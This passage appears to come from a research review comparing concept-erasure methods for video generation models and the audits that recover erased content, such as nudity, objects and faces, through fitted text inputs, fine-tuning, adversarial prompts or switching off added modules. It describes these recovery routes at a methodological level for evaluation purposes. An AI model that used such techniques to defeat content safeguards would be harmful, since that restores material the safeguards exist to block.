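In the last row, the audit recovered nothing, and the face became less like Trump's than it was after erasure. Xie and colleagues interpret this as near-complete removal, but by their own rule a failed fit cannot show that. They describe the rise in similarity to Obama on the same backbone as a 57.5% relative improvement, but it recovers only about 6% of the similarity that erasure removed. The other two rises recover 8% and 9%.

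### Where people and detectors disagree

Xie and colleagues also had people rate the clips without knowing which model made them. They describe the ratings as yes-or-no judgments, but many averages are above 1, so the scale must have had more than two levels. The table compares the direction of change in the two measures.

| Target, method and backbone | Detector, erased → audited | Human score, erased → audited |
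|---|---|---|
| Objects, negative prompting, CogVideoX-2B | 25.03% → 35.00% | 1.215 → 0.835 |
| Objects, SAFREE, CogVideoX-2B | 14.51% → 19.50% | 0.660 → 0.790 |
| Objects, T2VUnlearning, CogVideoX-2B | 7.44% → 10.32% | 0.695 → 0.515 |
| Nudity, negative prompting, CogVideoX-5B | 47.08% → 61.76% | 1.420 → 1.310 |
| Nudity, SAFREE, Wan2.2-5B | 45.76% → 51.68% | 0.700 → 1.270 |
| Two faces, T2VUnlearning, CogVideoX-2B | 0.265 → 0.290 | 0.825 → 0.550 |

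In four of the six rows, the detector found more of the target after the audit, while human raters saw less. Xie and colleagues say that the two measures agree on the 5B models, but the result for negative prompting on CogVideoX-5B contradicts this. The raters also agreed only moderately. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.34 for objects and 0.21 for faces on CogVideoX-2B.

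People and detectors can agree closely on ordinary clips. Li and colleagues had people rate clips from four versions of Wan2.1, and the ratings put the versions in the same order as their object classifier did. FADE scored 5 out of 100 with people and 4.9 with the classifier, while VideoEraser scored 15 and 15.5.

The disagreement in PROBE may therefore come from fitted inputs producing unusual pictures. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, audited erased image models by adding internal features of the original model during generation. Some outputs that their detectors counted as recovered showed only the target's texture or some of its parts. If so, PROBE's object results may overstate how often a recognisable object returns. The evidence that nudity returns is stronger, especially for SAFREE on Wan2.2-5B, where people saw about as much nudity after the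 audit as in the unedited model's clips (1.270 compared with 1.250).

### Whether the content came from the model

A concept that returns through textual inversion may not have still been represented separately in the erased model. Textual inversion is a common way to make a generator depict something specific that its vocabulary has no word for, such as one person's dog. It fits a vector that describes the new thing in terms of what the model can already draw. An erased model might likewise assemble a parachute from a canopy and ropes without any separate representation of parachutes.

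This makes no difference to a developer who wants no parachutes in the output, because the model can still produce them. But it weakens Xie and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the erased concept remains in the model's internal representations.

Audits of image models face the same problem. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) searches for the starting noise from which an erased model reproduces a given picture. The paper discusses whether this search is too powerful, since the model could also reproduce a scrambled picture of a church, though less accurately. Shi and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model in their audit built the target from the information they supplied.

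Shi and colleagues include a control that PROBE lacks. They also add randomly chosen features of the same strength, which rarely bring the target back. On an image model with cats erased by UCE, cats returned in 76% of images with the selected features and in none with the random ones. An equivalent control for PROBE would use something the unedited model cannot draw, such as a tench for Wan2.1. If a fitted input made Wan2.1 draw one, the input would have to be supplying some of the content.

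### Whether deeper edits remove more

Xie and colleagues conclude that erasure is more robust the deeper it intervenes, from the input (negative prompting) through attention (SAFREE) to the weights (T2VUnlearning). They tested only one method at each level, so the ranking may reflect the strengths of these particular methods. It also doesn't hold on Wan2.2-5B, where almost the same share of the erased nudity returned with SAFREE (28%) and T2VUnlearning (26%). Measured in percentage points, the most nudity returned with T2VUnlearning of the three.

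Lu and colleagues ran a broader test on the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4. All seven methods in the table edit the model's weights. The columns show how often a classifier recognised the erased concept with ordinary prompts and with a fitted text input like PROBE's, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts.

| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, fitted input | Unrelated concepts |
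|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE (repeated closed-form edits) | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO (search for evasive inputs, then fine-tuning) | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector (reversed fine-tuning) | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods look nearly perfect. With the fitted input, their results range from 0.6% to 71.2%, so editing the weights does not by itself remove a concept. The three most resistant methods also do the most damage to unrelated concepts, which suggests that some of their resistance comes from general damage to the model.

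ESD-u changes more of the network than ESD-x and resists the fitted input better, which supports the idea that depth matters. But *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning after erasure brought back Van Gogh's style in the ESD-u model but not in the ESD-x model. The paper attributes this to ESD-u changing the same weights as ordinary fine-tuning, which can therefore reverse the edit.

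Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a concept's return afterward shows that the edit was not durable, but it doesn't show that the erased model could still generate the concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that light fine-tuning brought back concepts that UCE and ESD had erased. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) warns that this can happen by accident when a developer updates an erased model for another purpose.

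A method that resists one test may fail another. RECE's rate was 58.2% when Lu and colleagues fitted an input, but only 7.2% when they searched for adversarial prompts. STEREO resisted both, but the concept appeared in 21.2% of the images that the unedited model started and STEREO completed. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) bypasses the text to probe an image model's denoiser directly, and also finds that erased concepts remain recoverable.

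### Later tests on video models

*CleanVideo* tests two recovery attacks on CogVideoX-2B after nudity erasure. Under these attacks, the unsafe rates were 22% and 28% for CleanVideo and 27% and 33% for T2VUnlearning. The attacks leave CleanVideo's modules in place, but anyone with the files can switch the modules off. Several papers test erased models with adversarial prompts, and none reports complete resistance.

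As of October 2026, there seem to be no other recovery tests of this kind on erased video models. Neither PROBE nor *CleanVideo* includes FADE or EraseAnything++. Li and colleagues leave attacks aimed at FADE's router and frame gate to future work.

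## Why the same method scores differently in different papers

T2VUnlearning, Ye and colleagues' fine-tuning method, is a common baseline in papers on video erasure. Its published scores range from nearly complete erasure to almost none. The table shows its results for erasing objects. The last column is the score after erasure divided by the unedited model's score, or the share of the target that is left.

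| Tested by | Backbone | Measure | Unedited | T2VUnlearning | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | CogVideoX-2B | Frames with the target as top class (%) | 78.4 | 7.6 | 10% |
| Xie and colleagues | CogVideoX-2B | Frames with the target as top class (%) | 56.2 | 7.4 | 13% |
| Xie and colleagues | Wan2.2-5B | Frames with the target as top class (%) | 61.8 | 24.5 | 40% |
| *CleanVideo* | CogVideoX-2B | Clips with the target in any frame (%) | 73 | 31 | 42% |
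| Li and colleagues | Wan2.1-1.3B | Average confidence of a ten-class classifier | 77.8 | 65.7 | 84% |

The CogVideoX-2B results in Xie and colleagues' CLEAR paper and PROBE audit match in all ten classes, so they count as one measurement.

The table omits Fan and colleagues' result of 7.6% on Open-Sora because it is identical to Ye and colleagues' figure for CogVideoX-2B. Fan and colleagues say they matched the settings of earlier work, but that would not produce identical scores on a different backbone. They also say the volunteers in their human study rated the same Open-Sora clips used in the object test. If they still have the baseline clips, they could settle the question by scoring them again.

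### Nudity results agree better

Four groups have measured how well T2VUnlearning removes nudity from the backbones it was designed for. Each cell shows the percentage of frames flagged before and after erasure, with the remaining share in brackets.

| Backbone | Ye and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Nguyen and Patel | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 57.1 → 19.7 (35%) | 56.1 → 19.6 (35%) | 28.1 → 10.8 (38%) | – |
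| CogVideoX-5B | 61.8 → 16.5 (27%) | 56.1 → 11.1 (20%) | 36.4 → 10.6 (29%) | 28.3 → 2.9 (10%) |
| HunyuanVideo | 78.1 → 12.7 (16%) | 78.6 → 16.7 (21%) | 59.9 → 9.2 (15%) | 68.1 → 10.9 (16%) |

The raw rates of flagged frames can differ by a factor of two between papers. Using the same Gen prompts, Ye and colleagues flagged 57.1% of the unedited CogVideoX-2B model's frames, while Nguyen and Patel flagged 28.1%. A stricter detector threshold or a shorter list of body parts could explain the lower rate. Dividing each paper's rate after erasure by its unedited rate removes most of the difference. The resulting shares are within six points of each other on CogVideoX-2B and HunyuanVideo, but vary more on CogVideoX-5B.

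Competitors can reproduce T2VUnlearning's nudity results fairly well on CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo. The largest disagreements are on Wan, which Ye and colleagues did not test.

### The unedited model as a check

Scores for unedited models show how much the test matters, because no erasure method affects them. For objects on CogVideoX-2B, Ye and colleagues report 78.4% and Xie and colleagues report 56.2%. Both count frames in which the target is the top class, and both appear to use 20 clips of 17 frames per class. The 22-point difference must come from something else, such as the prompts, seeds or sampling settings.

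Results can also vary within one research group. For the unedited CogVideoX-2B model on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, Xie and colleagues report a nudity rate of 31.8% in the CLEAR paper and 36.5% in the PROBE paper. For golf balls under negative prompting, they report 88.8% in CLEAR and 70.3% in PROBE, but the figures for the other nine classes match. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little.

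Clip length probably explains little of the gap in the object results. It strongly affects any-frame leakage, but it changes the average over frames only if the concept becomes more or less common as the clip goes on. The reactivation curves for parachutes under T2VUnlearning were flat over 17 frames. Leakage could still change later in an 81-frame clip, but the concept would have to appear in most of the frames for the average to reach Li and colleagues' figure.

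### How much depends on the backbone

Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence that the backbone matters, because they tested T2VUnlearning on two backbones with the same classifier rule. The share left rose from 13% on CogVideoX-2B to 40% on Wan2.2-5B. But the individual classes on Wan2.2-5B varied widely:

| Class | Unedited Wan2.2-5B | After T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 100.0% | 0.8% |
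| Garbage truck | 85.0% | 7.4% |
| Parachute | 89.6% | 57.0% |
| Gas pump | 79.8% | 71.8% |

The method almost completely removed golf balls on Wan2.2-5B, so it does not fail on that model in general. The gas-pump training run may have gone badly, since the same method reduced gas pumps from 79.1% to 5.9% on CogVideoX-2B.

T2VUnlearning failed more uniformly on Wan2.1-1.3B, where Li and colleagues found that it removed between 9% and 28% of each class. This kind of training seems able to work on Wan2.1, because adapters that Li and colleagues trained with a similar objective, without their weight edit, reduced object presence to 17.1.

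Li and colleagues also ran VideoEraser on four backbones. On the five classes they tested on all four, it left between 19% and 24% of the object presence. A sampling-time method that works on the model's predictions may transfer more easily than one that needs new training. Li and colleagues didn't run T2VUnlearning on CogVideoX-2B, which would have shown whether their version reproduces its developers' results.

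HunyuanVideo is a clearer case of a backbone that affects a whole family of methods. *CleanVideo* reports that sampling-time methods fail on it, and Rudnik and colleagues found that negative prompting left slightly more unsafe clips than the unedited model (55.8% versus 53.1%). This is likely because HunyuanVideo's training builds guidance into the model's predictions, so the standard sampler has no separate empty-prompt prediction for negative prompting to replace. VideoEraser did well in Li and colleagues' tests, but those tests used the successor model, HunyuanVideo-1.5.

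### Settings chosen by competitors

Anyone who moves T2VUnlearning to Wan2.1 has to choose erasure strengths, penalties, adapter positions, and training prompts that suit the new backbone. Ye and colleagues used different strengths and penalties for CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, so neither set is an obvious default. They placed their adapters after the full-attention layers, whereas Wan2.1 has separate layers for self-attention and cross-attention.

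Such choices can change scores a lot. In the HunyuanVideo ablation described earlier, the share of nudity remaining rose from 16% to 49% with a lower erasure strength, and to 65% without detailed training prompts. One poor choice could therefore account for much of the gap between 10% and 84% in the object results.

The Fréchet video distance on unrelated clips rose by 46%, slightly more than with VideoEraser. It should have risen little if Li and colleagues had only set the erasure strength too low. The adapters seem to have changed the model considerably without effectively erasing the target concepts. This could happen if the training prompts or attention masks were unsuitable, or if adapters for different concepts interfered with each other. Li and colleagues don't publish their settings for the baselines, so readers can't tell from the paper which explanation is right.

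### Erasing ten concepts at once

Li and colleagues required every baseline to erase all the classes at once. This probably hurts T2VUnlearning, which Ye and colleagues trained on one class at a time. VideoEraser receives its target during sampling, so it doesn't have this limitation.

*CleanVideo* gives a rough estimate of the effect. In its test, T2VUnlearning was used to erase five objects together, and the objects still appeared in 32.1% of frames. Ye and colleagues, using the same top-five rule, found 22.9% when erasing one object at a time. If the two tests are comparable, erasing five objects together weakens the method somewhat, but much less than switching to Wan2.1 does.

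Li and colleagues measured how their own method's scores change between one and ten classes, but not how the baselines' scores do. Running T2VUnlearning on Wan2.1 with a single class would separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of the backbone.

### VideoEraser and the refusal vector

Other methods' scores also change when competitors test them.

| Method | Tested by | Backbone | Target and measure | Unedited | After erasure |
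|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoEraser | Its developers | CogVideoX-5B | Chain saws, classifier confidence | 64.0 | 0.1 |
| VideoEraser | Li and colleagues | CogVideoX-2B | Chain saws, classifier confidence | 68.5 | 21.7 |
| VideoEraser | Xie and colleagues | CogVideoX-2B | Nudity, % of frames | 56.1 | 19.2 |
| VideoEraser | Li and colleagues | CogVideoX-2B | Nudity, % of frames | 79 | 49 |
| Refusal vector | Its developers | Open-Sora | Five unsafe categories, % of clips | 48.9 | 12.6 |
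| Refusal vector | Chen and Feng | Open-Sora 2.0 | Five targets, % of frames | – | 69.8 |
| Refusal vector | Li and colleagues | Wan2.1-1.3B | Nudity, % of frames | 84 | 54 |
| Refusal vector | Li and colleagues | Wan2.1-1.3B | Objects, classifier confidence | 77.8 | 60.1 |

Two papers test VideoEraser on nudity with the same backbone and the same detector, NudeNet, but one reports 34% of the nudity remaining and the other 62%. Li and colleagues used the I2P prompts and Xie and colleagues used a different set, so the prompts are a likely cause of the difference, along with the detector settings.

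The backbone plausibly explains part of the difference in the refusal vector's scores. Li and colleagues point out that its developers designed it for Open-Sora 2.0, which has text-only feed-forward layers. Wan2.1 has no such layers, and editing its video feed-forward layers instead damaged motion in the pilot runs described earlier. CogVideoX-2B also lacks text-only feed-forward layers, and the refusal vector left 75% of object presence on that backbone. HunyuanVideo-1.5 has them, but Li and colleagues publish no refusal-vector result for it.

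However, Chen and Feng also got poor results with the refusal vector on Open-Sora 2.0, the backbone it was designed for. They still found nudity in 65.5% of frames, whereas its developers found that only 13.4% of clips for pornography prompts were unsafe. The two tests used different prompts and judges (a frame classifier and GPT-4o, respectively), and Chen and Feng may have used less suitable settings.

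These differences can change which method looks better. In Li and colleagues' object test, VideoEraser beat T2VUnlearning by a wide margin. VideoEraser also did better on 16 of 20 forceful actions in Liu and Zhang's test on Wan2.1, although two of those wins were by only 0.01 and the motion score is noisy. On CogVideoX-2B, Xie and colleagues found almost no difference for nudity (19.2% and 19.6%), but VideoEraser did better on faces (average similarity of 0.114 compared with 0.208). Fan and colleagues found less concept drift with T2VUnlearning. VideoEraser's clear lead on Wan2.1 may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of setting up T2VUnlearning on that model.

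### Do classifiers and people agree?

Scores could also differ because a classifier detects objects that people would not see. Li and colleagues tested this by scoring clips from four systems with the ResNet-50 classifier, a vision-language model and the human ratings mentioned earlier. They used the vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to check whether the target was present in each frame. For the human ratings, people scored shuffled clips from 0 (absent) to 4 (clearly present) without knowing which system had made them, and Li and colleagues rescaled the averages to 0–100.

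| Judge | Unedited Wan2.1 | Refusal vector | VideoEraser | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 77.8 | 60.1 | 15.5 | 4.9 |
| Vision-language model | 73.6 | 56.7 | 14.7 | 4.8 |
| People | 74 | 57 | 15 | 5 |

All three judges rank the systems in the same order, and their scores differ by at most about four points, so the choice of classifier doesn't explain the refusal vector's poor result on Wan2.1. But the check didn't include T2VUnlearning, the baseline with the most disputed score. Li and colleagues also don't report the exact number of raters or how well they agreed.

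The agreement validates the measurement of a concept's average presence, but not the detection of brief returns. An average human score of 5 corresponds to 0.2 on the original scale. If people rated all 225 clips in the object benchmark, that average could come from about 11 clips rated 4 or 45 clips rated 1, with the rest rated 0. The raters gave each clip one score, so their answers don't show whether they noticed a parachute that appeared for a quarter of a second.

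The vision-language model could have provided a better test because it was applied to every frame. Li and colleagues could calculate the peak frame and the reactivation gap from its outputs, but they report only the average, so their evidence that the frame gate reduces the gap depends on the classifier alone.

Detector and human scores agreed less in the PROBE audit, even before the recovery test. Xie and colleagues found that negative prompting on Wan2.2-5B lowered NudeNet's rate from 67.3% to 56.1%, a modest improvement, but human raters saw none, and their average score for nudity rose from 1.25 to 1.52. Nudity may be harder to judge consistently than a garbage truck, since people have to decide how much exposed skin counts.

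### No neutral comparison

As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent comparison of video erasure methods and no shared benchmark. Image researchers have a benchmark, EMMA, which Xie and colleagues cite, but it does not test whether erased concepts can be recovered.

Chen and Feng's evaluation framework could serve as a shared benchmark, but they introduced it together with their own method. PROBE compares only other researchers' methods, but the PROBE team later published a competing method, CLEAR. Ping Liu is an author of PROBE, CLEAR and MUTE, so agreement among those three papers is not independent confirmation.

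A neutral tester could resolve some of the disagreements with existing code. Xie and colleagues have released PROBE's code, which supports negative prompting, SAFREE and T2VUnlearning, and Fan and colleagues have released theirs. The tester could first run each method on its developers' backbone and check that it reproduces the published result. If it does, a poor score on a new backbone would be better evidence against the method, provided that the tester also published the settings and tuned every method with the same effort.
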